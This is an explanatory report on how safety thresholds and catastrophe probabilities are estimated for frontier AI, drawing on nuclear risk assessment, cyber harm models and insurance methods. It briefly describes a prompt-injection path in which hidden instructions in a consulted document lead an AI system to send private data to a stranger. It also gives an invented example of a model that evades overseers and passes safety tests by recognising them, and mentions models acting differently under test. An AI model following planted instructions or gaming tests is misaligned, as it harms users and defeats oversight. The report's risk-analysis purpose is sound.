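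For ransomware attacks on large companies, the paper assumes 50,000 attempts a year without AI. A model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add 10 percent, or 5,000 attempts. If 60 percent of these succeed and each success costs $4 million, the added harm is $12 billion a year. The total for ten types of attack is $67.9 billion with public access, but it varies greatly with the form of release.

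| Who can use the model | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | $135.8 billion |
| The public, through the developer's servers | $67.9 billion |
| The public, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with $1 billion, a figure from California law. Safeguards would have to remove about 98.5 percent of the exposure that comes with public access to get below it. They acknowledge that the comparison is loose, because the legal figure applies to damage from one incident and their totals cover a whole year.

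They also acknowledge that little evidence supports the inputs. They start from $500 billion a year in global cybercrime, but the figure could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The exposure factors are their own guesses. In the ransomware example, they use a 60 percent success rate from a test of the model, but multiplying the chances of success at each stage of an attack gives 8.4 percent. The totals also leave out any help AI gives defenders.

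Most of these doubts don't change the conclusion about public access, because $67.9 billion is so far above the $1 billion limit. But the size of that gap also makes the limit a poor way to tell models apart. Nearly three-quarters of the total comes from phishing, fraud and other attacks that need little skill. On the paper's figures, public access to a model that completed no sophisticated intrusions in testing would still add $49.9 billion a year.

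### The cyber floor

The lowest threshold that the paper proposes for cyberattacks uses a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network and does not depend on the dollar figures. A model crosses it if it sometimes completes the whole attack with a budget of 100 million *tokens*, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. No tested model released before April 2026 managed this, but two released that month did. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 at first and 6 of 10 in a later evaluation.

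Anterola and colleagues chose the boundary between never succeeding and sometimes succeeding because it is harder to dispute than a particular success rate, such as 5 percent. To avoid reacting to a fluke, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the type of interval they specify, the lower end is above zero as soon as a model succeeds once, no matter how many other attempts fail. The rule therefore protects against flukes no better than counting successes does.

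OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as having "High" cyber capability under its own framework and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored higher, but Anthropic's framework had no cyber threshold. Under the proposed shared floor, both models would have triggered stronger safeguards in April 2026.

The floor is less useful for deciding when to lift a restriction. One success is enough to show that a model has the ability, but a model could fail ten times and still have it. Success rates on this test rise with the token budget and had not levelled off at 100 million tokens, so a model that fails might succeed with a larger budget.

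### Why there is no floor for biology

Anterola and colleagues decline to set a floor for biological weapons. Investigators can count ransomware attacks and correct a bad estimate, but sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that N is close to zero, nobody has observed P for a complete attack, and h is hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three, but they have no record to check their estimates against.

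The paper divides an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiplies the chances of success at each stage to get the overall chance. AI helps most with the stages that depend on information. Other stages need materials and practical skill, and if those stages remain very difficult, better planning alone does little to raise the overall chance. According to the paper, laboratory automation and new design tools are already weakening these barriers.

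Most existing tests cover the stages where AI has already helped most. Anthropic's trials with human participants come closest to covering a whole attack. Claude Opus 4 raised participants' scores for written laboratory plans to 1.82 times the level without it, and Opus 4.5 raised them to 1.97 times, just below the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small, and a model might have given less help if it detected that the trial was a test, so these results may be weak evidence of a trend.

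The paper does describe a possible floor for use once experts have produced better estimates. A model would cross it if simulations at the cautious end of the range showed, for example, a doubling of attackers' chance of success, with the gain coming from the most difficult stages. But doubling a chance of 1 in 100 adds far more risk than doubling a chance of 1 in a billion. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* therefore recommends stating increases in absolute terms, since a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

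### A speed limit for automated AI research

The third subject in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* is AI that does AI research. Anterola and colleagues worry that it could make models harder to understand and increase the risk of loss of control. They don't try to calculate the harm, because such research has no historical precedent. Their threshold is progress at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months.

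They apply it to Mythos Preview using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's best score rose from 145 to 161 in 134 days, or about 44 points a year. The earlier trend was about 16 points a year, so progress was 2.7 times as fast and did not cross the threshold. Outsiders can easily repeat this calculation, which is an advantage over a probability, but they can't use it to tell whether the chance of losing control is 0.002 percent or 20 percent.

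### What laws and company frameworks require

The laws that now apply to frontier AI companies define the harm to be avoided but not how unlikely it has to be. California's SB 53 covers risks that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figures, according to Anterola and colleagues. Britain's limit on industrial accidents also starts at 50 deaths, but it sets a maximum frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. A company could comply with SB 53 while believing such an incident was quite likely, as long as it published a framework for managing the risk and followed it. The law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework.

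Companies can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice and giving regulators a safety framework that meets the code's criteria, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025). The code requires each company to define and justify how it decides that a risk is acceptable, but sets no maximum probability. Companies normally define acceptable risk by measurable levels of capability, and may add estimates of risk.

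At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. They could base these on capabilities, risk estimates or other measures, and the leading companies chose capabilities. Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to describing risk, since its cyber threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", though without specifying how much harm counts as severe.

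Companies have had trouble deciding whether a model has crossed their own thresholds when those thresholds have no number. Anthropic's framework of April 2026 has an upper threshold for models that "significantly help" expert-backed teams make weapons deadlier than any past catastrophe. The company then said that many existing models already met this description if read literally, and that it would probably revise the wording. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 had reached its "High" threshold for biology but treated the model as if it had. Anthropic took the same precaution with Claude Opus 4. This precaution is sensible when adding safeguards, and a condition for lifting a cap would need a matching rule that keeps the cap in place while the evidence is unclear.

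Stelling, Murray and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve AI companies' safety frameworks in December 2025 on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its *risk tolerance*, the maximum risk it will accept, stated as a probability and a severity. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving them a measurable meaning. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

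These scores measure what companies had written down, so a low score doesn't prove that a company behaves recklessly, and some frameworks have changed since. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best commitments from all twelve would score 75 percent on governance, where companies can borrow from older industries, but only 39 percent on analysing and evaluating risk. Several companies measured their risk relative to competitors, which would let standards fall across the industry without any company exceeding its own threshold.

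## How nuclear accident probabilities are calculated, and how they compare with the record

A risk limit is only useful if someone can estimate the risk. Nuclear engineers have done this since the 1970s with probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), and the world's reactors have now run long enough to roughly check the results. Reactors have suffered core damage about once per 2,000 to 5,000 years of reactor operation, depending on which accidents one counts. By 2008, the average calculated rate for American plants was about once per 50,000 years of reactor operation.

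### From a failed pump to a damaged core

A reactor still produces heat after it shuts down because the radioactive material in its fuel keeps decaying. Without cooling, that heat can melt the fuel. Assessments of core damage therefore focus mostly on how a plant could lose its cooling.

Analysts begin with a list of *initiating events*, such as a burst pipe or a power grid failure, and estimate how often each will happen. For each event they draw an *event tree*, a diagram that branches wherever a safety system should respond, with one branch for success and another for failure. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence, and some paths end in core damage. To find the probability that a safety system fails, analysts draw a *fault tree*, which works backwards from the failure to its possible causes. If several causes must occur together, analysts join them with an AND gate and multiply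 their probabilities. If any one cause is enough, they use an OR gate and add the probabilities, which is roughly correct when the causes are rare.

Suppose a plant loses its normal cooling once in ten years and has two backup pumps, either of which can cool the core. (All the figures are invented.) A pump fails if its motor doesn't start (4 times in 1,000), its valve sticks (3 in 1,000) or a worker has left it switched off after maintenance (3 in 1,000). Any of these is enough, so each pump fails about one time in a hundred. Core damage requires both pumps to fail. If the failures are independent, its frequency is

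0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000 per year.

The analysts repeat this for each of the other initiating events and add up the results. Suppose a large pipe bursts once in 10,000 years and the core then needs both pumps. The chance that at least one fails is about 2 in 100, so this sequence adds 2 × 10⁻⁶ per year and the plant's core damage frequency becomes 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per year.

A real assessment is far larger. The one for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland contains 4,260 fault trees and 21,730 basic events, with more than 10,000 pages of documentation, according to *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018).

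Many of the failure rates for pumps and valves come from records of similar equipment. Human behaviour is harder to quantify, and analysts can estimate the risk too low or too high as a result. The Union of Concerned Scientists says risk studies assume workers make far fewer mistakes than operating experience shows. But workers also rescue plants in ways that no fault tree includes, as the staff of the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama did during a fire in 1975.

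### When one cause disables both pumps

The multiplication in the example is valid only if the failure of one pump doesn't make the failure of the other more likely. Two identical pumps may have the same manufacturing defect or stand in the same flooded basement, or the same worker may have left both switched off. When a single cause like these disables both pumps, engineers call it a *common-cause failure*.

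Suppose a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables both. The chance of losing both pumps this way is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. The chance that they fail separately is 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.00008. Adding the two and multiplying by 0.1 per year gives a core damage frequency of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per year, or roughly 1 in 10,000. That is about eleven times the earlier answer, although each pump is as reliable as before.

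Adding another pump of the same kind barely helps if a common cause would disable all the pumps, but adding one of a different design helps a great deal, provided it shares no cause of failure with the others.

| Backup pumps | Core damage per year if all failures are independent | If a tenth of failures disable every identical pump |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical | 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Three identical | 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
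| Two identical and one of a different design | 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

Very low accident probabilities often come from multiplying the probabilities of separate failures as if they were independent. In 1966 General Electric put the chance of a catastrophic failure of its reactors at one in a million per year, reasoning that each of three major subsystems would fail once in a hundred years. *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (Raju, 2016) repeats this example and adds one from Fukushima, where the 2011 tsunami disabled 12 of 13 backup diesel generators at once. If each generator had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the rest, the chance of losing exactly 12 would be about 1 in 100 billion.

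### The 1975 study and its reviewers

General Electric first tried to calculate the probability of a reactor disaster in 1953, for the plutonium reactors it ran at Hanford in Washington State. Eight months later the company realised it could not produce realistic figures. Its engineers could not imagine all the paths to failure, and *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016) adds that they did not know enough statistics, while the company's statisticians did not know the reactors. General Electric kept studying how often components fail, but its staff admitted in 1964 that they had failed to build a working model. The company and others in the nuclear industry then adopted fault trees from the aerospace industry.

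The first full assessment was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), directed by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It took three years and cost about $4 million. Rasmussen's team estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, with an uncertainty of a factor of 5 either way, or between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 100,000. In the summary, the team compared the danger from 100 reactors to that from meteorites. They conceded that nobody could prove their list of accidents complete, but thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would significantly change the total.

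Critics in Congress and elsewhere objected, and the NRC appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis, including both critics and defenders of the study. In the *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), they could not say whether the figure of 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low, but they were certain that the true uncertainty was larger than a factor of 5. The original study had too little data for many components and used some indefensible statistics. It also examined only two reactors in detail and applied the results to about a hundred without allowing for the extra uncertainty.

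The reviewers' harshest criticism concerned common-cause failure. Rasmussen's team wanted the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, would all fail to enter the core. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If rods fail independently, the chance that all three fail is (10⁻⁴)³ = 10⁻¹². If one failure in a hundred affects all three, the chance is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶. The team had no evidence for any value in between, so it took the geometric mean:

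√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

An ordinary average of the same two numbers is 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times as high. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". They preferred an NRC staff estimate based on operating experience, including a test in Germany that found a reactor's emergency shutdown system out of order. That estimate put the chance of a failed shutdown four to five times higher than the study had.

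Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* concluded that the study was most likely too pessimistic, with an average result 12 times too high, though the result could be too low by a factor of up to 4. It also found that the study's error bars were too small by a factor of 13. Lewis said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television broadcast *Nuclear Reactors* that he thought Rasmussen himself agreed about the uncertainty.

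In a January 1979 policy statement, the NRC announced that it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. It still supported wider use of the method, which the reviewers had called sound. But one of the seven reviewers, Frank von Hippel, questioned whether PRA could ever give high confidence that the probability of a core melt was well below the limit already set by experience. A low risk limit for AI would require that kind of confidence.

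### Three accidents

The accident at Three Mile Island happened in March 1979, two months after the NRC's statement. A relief valve stuck open, cooling water escaped, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. Wellock (2011), in *The Reactor Safety Study*, points out that Rasmussen's team had found that small coolant leaks and operator error contributed significantly to the risk of a meltdown. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and inspection priorities did not reflect this finding. The accident restored PRA's reputation, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman considered the method important in reviewing licences and new designs.

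One accident is weak evidence about whether 1 in 20,000 was right. By Wheatley and colleagues' count, American reactors had run for a total of about 860 years by the end of 1979. The chance of at least one core melt in that time was about 4 percent at the study's central estimate and about 19 percent at the top of its range. Near misses provide stronger evidence, and the NRC later used them to estimate a core damage frequency of 2.3 × 10⁻³, or about 1 in 430, for 1969 to 1979. That is 46 times the study's central estimate, far above the top of its range, which was 5 times the central estimate.

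The Chernobyl accident in 1986 was outside the study's scope because Rasmussen's team had considered only the two types of water-cooled reactor then in use in the United States. The plant's operators had disabled several safety systems to carry out a test. An assessment that treats safety system failures as random does not account for operators switching the systems off.

At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the plant's outside power, a tsunami flooded its generators, and three reactor cores melted. Rasmussen's team had considered earthquakes and floods and concluded that earthquakes added a negligible amount to the total, but the Lewis group was unconvinced. Luck and skill helped keep all the cores intact at Fukushima Daini, a few miles away, where one of four outside power lines survived and the staff prevented a meltdown. The accident also exposed a weakness in quoting risk per reactor,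 because one tsunami damaged three reactors. Risk at sites with several reactors is still an emerging problem for regulators, according to *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026).

### Counting accidents per reactor-year

Researchers calculate an accident rate by dividing the number of accidents by the years of operation, but they disagree about what counts as an accident. Wheatley and colleagues count five damaged cores: one each at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and three at Fukushima. They mention a common definition that requires at least 1 percent of the core to melt. Raju also includes smaller melts at commercial reactors, two at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980) and one at Greifswald in East Germany (1989). Both leave out accidents at experimental reactors.

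| What is counted | Damaged cores | Reactor-years | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raju's list | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Raju's list, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Wheatley and colleagues' list | 5 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| United States only | 1 | 4,300 | 1 in 4,300 |
| United States since 1980 | 0 | 3,440 | None observed |

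With so few accidents, chance could account for much of the difference between the record and a prediction. If accidents are independent and have a frequency of λ per reactor-year, the probability of exactly n accidents in T reactor-years is

P(n) = (λT)ⁿ e^(−λT) / n!

If every reactor had a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year, the NRC's benchmark, we would expect 1.5 accidents in 15,000 reactor-years, and the probability of three or more would be about 19 percent. The shorter list of three accidents, which counts Fukushima as one, is therefore compatible with the benchmark. Raju's list has six, and the probability of six or more is only about 1 in 200. If the frequency were 1 in 100,000 per year, the probability of three or more accidents would be about 1 in 2,000, so that frequency is almost certainly too low as an average for all the reactors that have operated.

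Raju mainly disputes the much lower figures that manufacturers give for new designs. Areva calculated a core damage frequency of 7.08 × 10⁻⁷ for its EPR reactor and Westinghouse 5.09 × 10⁻⁷ for its AP1000, while Indian officials gave 10⁻⁷ for the Russian reactors at Kudankulam. Raju starts by treating all accident frequencies as equally likely, then updates on the accident record. Even if Fukushima is counted as a single accident, this gives a probability of 4 × 10⁻²⁴ that the true frequency is 10⁻⁷ or lower.

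That rules out 10⁻⁷ for past reactors, but nobody claimed that figure for them, and none of the accidents involved a new design. Raju replies that the conclusion still holds if safety has improved exponentially over time. The manufacturers' figures can be right only if the new reactors are between about 550 and 3,900 times safer than the historical average. They may be much safer, but they have operated for too few years to confirm an improvement of that size.

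Raju also takes the industry's position on liability as a sign that it does not trust its own accident probabilities. Wheatley and colleagues put the average cost of a core damage accident at around $100 billion. At a frequency of 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year, the expected cost would be $10,000 per reactor each year, which a manufacturer could easily set aside. The argument is suggestive at best, because a company may refuse a liability that could bankrupt it however unlikely the accident is.

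### What near misses add

Wheatley and colleagues tried to use more of the record by including accidents that almost happened. For each incident, analysts estimate the probability that it would have damaged the core. If a plant loses grid power and one of its generators, and that situation leads to core damage one time in a thousand, the incident counts as 0.001 of an accident. Adding these fractions and dividing by the years of operation gives an estimate of the accident rate based on hundreds of incidents instead of a few disasters.

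The result for American reactors since 1980 is about 1 in 17,000, about a fortieth of the NRC's estimate for 1969 to 1979. Wheatley and colleagues credit the improvement to the changes the NRC required after Three Mile Island. They conclude that the evidence supports current American estimates below 1 in 10,000, and perhaps as low as 1 in 100,000 for plants with good safety systems and few external hazards. For Japan, South Korea and India together, the estimate is about 1 in 7,000 without the events of March 2011 and about 1 in 740 with them.

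This is the best evidence that PRA totals for present-day American plants are roughly right, but it is not an independent test, because the fractions come from PRA models or from rough severity scores. The check can therefore miss the same dangers the models miss. About 30 percent of the significant American near misses between 2000 and 2010 involved something the NRC's models did not capture. Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy*, which instead counts costly accidents worldwide, also reports a substantial fall after Chernobyl but little change since.

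### What the method is good for

PRA can help engineers choose between safety improvements even if its total is wrong. In the pump example, if an analyst knows only that common causes account for 5 to 20 percent of failures, the core damage frequency could be anywhere from 6 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁴. But across that whole range, adding a third identical pump would reduce the risk by at most 15 percent, while adding an independent pump of a different design would reduce it by about 99 percent.

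Rasmussen's team found that a problem with check valves, which are meant to let water flow in only one direction, contributed most to the risk of a core melt at one of the two reactors it studied. By 1978 the reactors with this weakness had dealt with it. The operator of the Beznau plant in Switzerland spent about half a billion dollars on safety systems in protected bunkers, and the plant's calculated core damage frequency fell sharply. Wheatley and colleagues consider such comparisons the main value of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), but note that governments and companies often rely on its overall risk estimates because they have no better source.

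The comparisons still depend on a known, fixed design. In one of the two reactors Rasmussen studied, a device that automatically stopped certain pumps cut the calculated probability of one type of core melt by a factor of 10. Many similar reactors did not have the device, so the result did not apply to them. Operators have to update the assessment whenever they change the plant.

PRA also depends on experience with the parts. Where data were thin, Lewis and colleagues accepted expert judgement, which they compared to betting on horses, where the odds match the results closely over many races. They trusted it much less for events nobody had any experience of, such as a reactor's main pressure vessel bursting. Analysts can also include only the failures that somebody has thought of. An AI model has few parts with a known failure rate, and its developer may replace it within months, so anyone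 adapting PRA to AI would start without much of the experience that the method relies on for reactors.

### Why regulators kept deterministic requirements

Rules that ignore probability have their own problems. In the late 1940s, an advisory committee under the physicist Edward Teller proposed keeping people away from a reactor by a distance that depended only on its power:

distance in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts)

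The formula required an empty zone 5 miles in radius around a 250-megawatt reactor at Hanford. For a large modern reactor, which produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, it would require 17 miles. Bartel recounts that the formula proved unworkable even at Hanford, one of the most isolated sites in the country. Regulators relied instead on deterministic requirements, based on a list of credible *design-basis accidents* such as the rupture of a major pipe. The list did not show which accidents contributed most to the risk, and it took a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to show how much came from small leaks and operator error.

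Regulators kept the older rules because they still protect people when the calculation is wrong. In the pump example, the core damage frequency is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10,000, depending on a common-cause fraction that engineers may dispute. A containment building is worth having in either case, and an inspector can confirm it exists without resolving that dispute. Requiring backup systems to differ in design and stand in separate rooms also reduces common-cause failures, including some that no analyst has listed.

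The NRC's advisers reasoned similarly when they drafted the first trial safety goals in 1980. According to the NRC history, they doubted that anyone could show with very high confidence that fuel would melt much less often than once in 10,000 reactor-years, given sabotage, earthquakes and other causes of multiple failures. They therefore proposed a separate limit on the chance of a large release once the fuel had melted, so that safety would not depend entirely on preventing a meltdown.

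Nuclear regulators generally use PRA to complement deterministic analysis. Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp report that regulators in Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no numerical risk criteria. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) found both probabilistic and deterministic requirements in all five fields it reviewed, including nuclear power, aviation and finance. It recommends that AI regulation combine them too, but warns that the deterministic part will be difficult. Engineers design a containment to withstand a known pressure, whereas an AI model's behaviour emerges from training, and its developers have no complete blueprint they could use to guarantee that it will never do certain things.

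## How AI catastrophe probabilities are estimated

Analysts who estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe have no past accidents to count and no parts with known failure rates. Some model particular attacks step by step, and others have adapted probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) or insurance methods. The most often quoted figures come from asking experts and forecasters for a probability. Their median answers for human extinction or a similar disaster within about a century have ranged from roughly 0.1 to 20 percent, depending on the group.

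### From a test score to a yearly loss

The most detailed models so far deal with cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step method. Analysts choose scenarios, break each one into measurable factors and estimate the yearly harm without AI. They then pick test results that indicate an AI system's capability, estimate how each factor changes with those results, and combine the estimates by simulation. A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states.

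One of the nine is a ransomware attack on a small company. A gang of about ten people breaks into a firm with 75 to 250 employees through unpatched software, copies its data, encrypts its systems and demands a ransom. The expected yearly harm is the number of gangs, times the attempts each gang makes in a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage from each success.

Nobody publishes a count of such gangs, so the analysts narrowed down a larger number. They assumed that 700 groups rent ransomware from bigger criminal organisations and that about 200 of these are the right size. Of those 200, 80 would attack firms this small, 32 of them would both steal and encrypt data, and about 10 of those would get in through unpatched software. Three rough calculations gave 150, 350 and 400 attempts a year per gang, and the analysts chose 200.

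An attack has to succeed at nine steps. Each chance in the table assumes that the earlier steps have worked.

| Step | Chance of success without AI |
|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% |
| Running malicious code | 50% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% |
| Finding the important systems and data | 85% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% |
| Collecting the data | 90% |
| Staying in contact with the malicious code | 90% |
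| Copying the data out | 85% |
| Encrypting the systems | 80% |
| All nine | 6.4% |

The analysts assumed that 30 percent of victims pay and that the average payment is $550,000, which comes to $165,000 per successful attack. Recovery costs another $650,000, so the total is about $0.8 million. The yearly harm without AI is then

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million.

These inputs are not fully independent. The estimate of 350 attempts is the number of successful attacks per criminal divided by an assumed success rate of 10 percent. Using the 6.4 percent success rate that the model produces gives nearly 550 attempts, which is above the range the analysts considered plausible.

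The model's result can at least be compared with actual ransom payments. In the model, about 100 criminals collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. If all of the roughly 3,000 people in the trade earned at the same rate, ransoms would total $600 million a year. Victims worldwide paid an estimated $813 million in 2024. A model of human extinction can't be checked this way because there is no comparable figure.

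### Adding AI to the model

To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues used two public tests of hacking ability. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. The analysts ranked the tasks by difficulty and tied each factor in their risk model to the hardest task that an AI system could complete. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier pilot and gives an example of this link. An expert learns that an AI system has solved a Cybench task called "Unbreakable" and raises their estimate of the chance of successfully writing malware by 5 percent.

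No data connect a test score to the success of real attacks, so these links rest on expert judgement. The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For ten factors at five levels of AI ability, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. The experts then discussed their reasons online and answered again. This process took so much of the experts' time that the researchers used it only for the ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, they had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, make the estimates while playing five types of security specialist. They also ran the ransomware scenario this way for comparison.

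A computer then drew random values from the experts' ranges and multiplied them, repeating this 100,000 times. This technique, called *Monte Carlo simulation*, produces a spread of possible totals instead of one figure. The simulated experts gave these results for ransomware.

| AI available to the gangs | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
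| A model that completes every task in both tests | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

With the best models of 2025, the high figure is about 200 times the low one. The most likely value is almost the same as the $102 million calculated without AI, but this doesn't mean AI made no difference, because the two were calculated differently. The $102 million is a product of best guesses, while the simulated totals have a long tail of expensive outcomes that raises their average well above the most likely value.

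The human experts expected AI to increase harm much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases by over ten times as much. The two groups agreed fairly closely on the chance of completing each step but disagreed about quantities, such as how many gangs would be active. Some answers were plainly odd. For example, one human expert's estimate for one factor was a third as large with AI as without it. The simulated experts concluded that AI reduced total harm in two of the nine scenarios, partly because they gave narrower ranges than the original analysts, which excluded the most expensive outcomes.

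Murray and colleagues recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that experts who disagree can identify which input they dispute. The risk models leave out any new defences and assume that attackers get full use of the AI system despite its safeguards. The estimates also go out of date quickly. Within six months of the October 2025 figures, two newer AI models had sometimes completed an entire simulated attack on a corporate network.

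The method has a more basic difficulty with catastrophes, because it estimates how much AI multiplies an existing harm. If nobody has ever attempted an attack, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying it by any factor still gives zero. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers sabotaging a uranium plant. Anterola and colleagues met a similar problem when they applied the method to biological weapons. Murray and colleagues also intend the method to cover loss of control. Analysts would then need to estimate how often an AI system starts to act against its overseers, and nobody has a baseline for that.

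### Adapting the reactor method

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) write in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that an AI system, unlike a reactor, may find new ways to fail while pursuing its objectives. They say that to a traditional risk assessor, it resembles "a control system whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation".

One version of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) for AI starts from a catalogue of what a system can do, what it knows, what it has access to and which parts of society it could harm. For each entry, assessors ask what would become possible if that one feature were as strong as it plausibly could be. They look for harm caused by competence as well as by error, since a system that plans well but ignores side effects could do more damage than one that plans badly.

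The assessors then trace paths from the system's features to potential harms and work backwards from harms to the features that would make them possible. In one example, an outsider adds a document with hidden instructions to a database that an AI system consults. The system later reads the document while answering an ordinary request, follows the instructions and sends private data to a stranger.

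For each path, the assessors choose a band for severity and another for likelihood, because they have too little evidence for exact figures. Murray and colleagues report the suggested formula for likelihood:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Suppose these probabilities are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01. Multiplying them gives a 0.0005 chance of harm, or 1 in 2,000. But if the plausible range for each probability spans a factor of ten, the chance of harm could lie anywhere in a range spanning a factor of 1,000.

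Likelihood bands reflect this uncertainty, but they can be too wide to show whether a risk is below a precise limit. If a band ran from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, an estimate in that band would not show whether the risk was below 1 in 50,000. A treaty could require the whole band to lie below the limit. This would also be consistent with how Wisakanto and colleagues settle disagreements, which is to compare the assessors' reasons and keep the highest reasonable estimate.

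The framework's final output is a report card of risk levels, with a written record of the evidence and assumptions behind each one. The record may be more useful to a treaty body than the risk levels, because a rival government's experts could use it to identify which assumption they disagree with.

### Bayesian networks

Touzet and colleagues point out that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to leave out how one probability depends on another. The same mistake made the two backup pumps in the earlier reactor example look ten times safer than they were. A *Bayesian network* represents these dependencies in a diagram where arrows connect causes to effects, and each item has a probability that depends on the items pointing to it. When new evidence arrives, analysts can update the whole network.

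Suppose analysts think there is a 10 percent chance that a new AI model would evade its overseers if it could. (All the figures are invented.) A harmless model always passes a certain safety test. A dangerous one passes half the time, because it sometimes recognises the test and behaves well. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 5.3 percent.

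If the model then passes a second, independent test, the chance falls to 2.7 percent. But if a model that recognises the first test always recognises the second too, the second pass gives no new evidence and the chance stays at 5.3 percent. To build the network, analysts have to state which assumption they believe, but they can't use the network to find out which is right.

Murray and colleagues built their ransomware model as a simple Bayesian network. Larger networks soon become hard to use. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the computation grows with the size of the network, and that experts struggle to give well-calibrated values for so many conditional probabilities.

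### Pricing disasters that nobody has seen

Every method described so far can miss a danger that nobody has thought of. Insurers face the same problem with terrorism. In 2024 a US government insurance programme asked them to estimate what they would owe after an attack that had never happened, in which a car bomb scattered radioactive caesium over Atlanta on a Tuesday morning. The estimate covered damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

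*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this routinely for AI. One team would write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes. Insurance underwriters would then estimate the likelihood and cost of each, whereas insurers in the Atlanta exercise estimated only the losses. The two groups would repeat the process, and decision-makers would receive a summary. Keeping the jobs separate makes it less likely that a gripping story will inflate the estimate of its probability.

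The proposal sorts catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined yet. Estimates based on history cover only the first group. Once someone imagines a new scenario, underwriters can give it a probability and a cost.

The underlying mathematics is a standard insurance model called a *compound Poisson process*. The total loss over t years is

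X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

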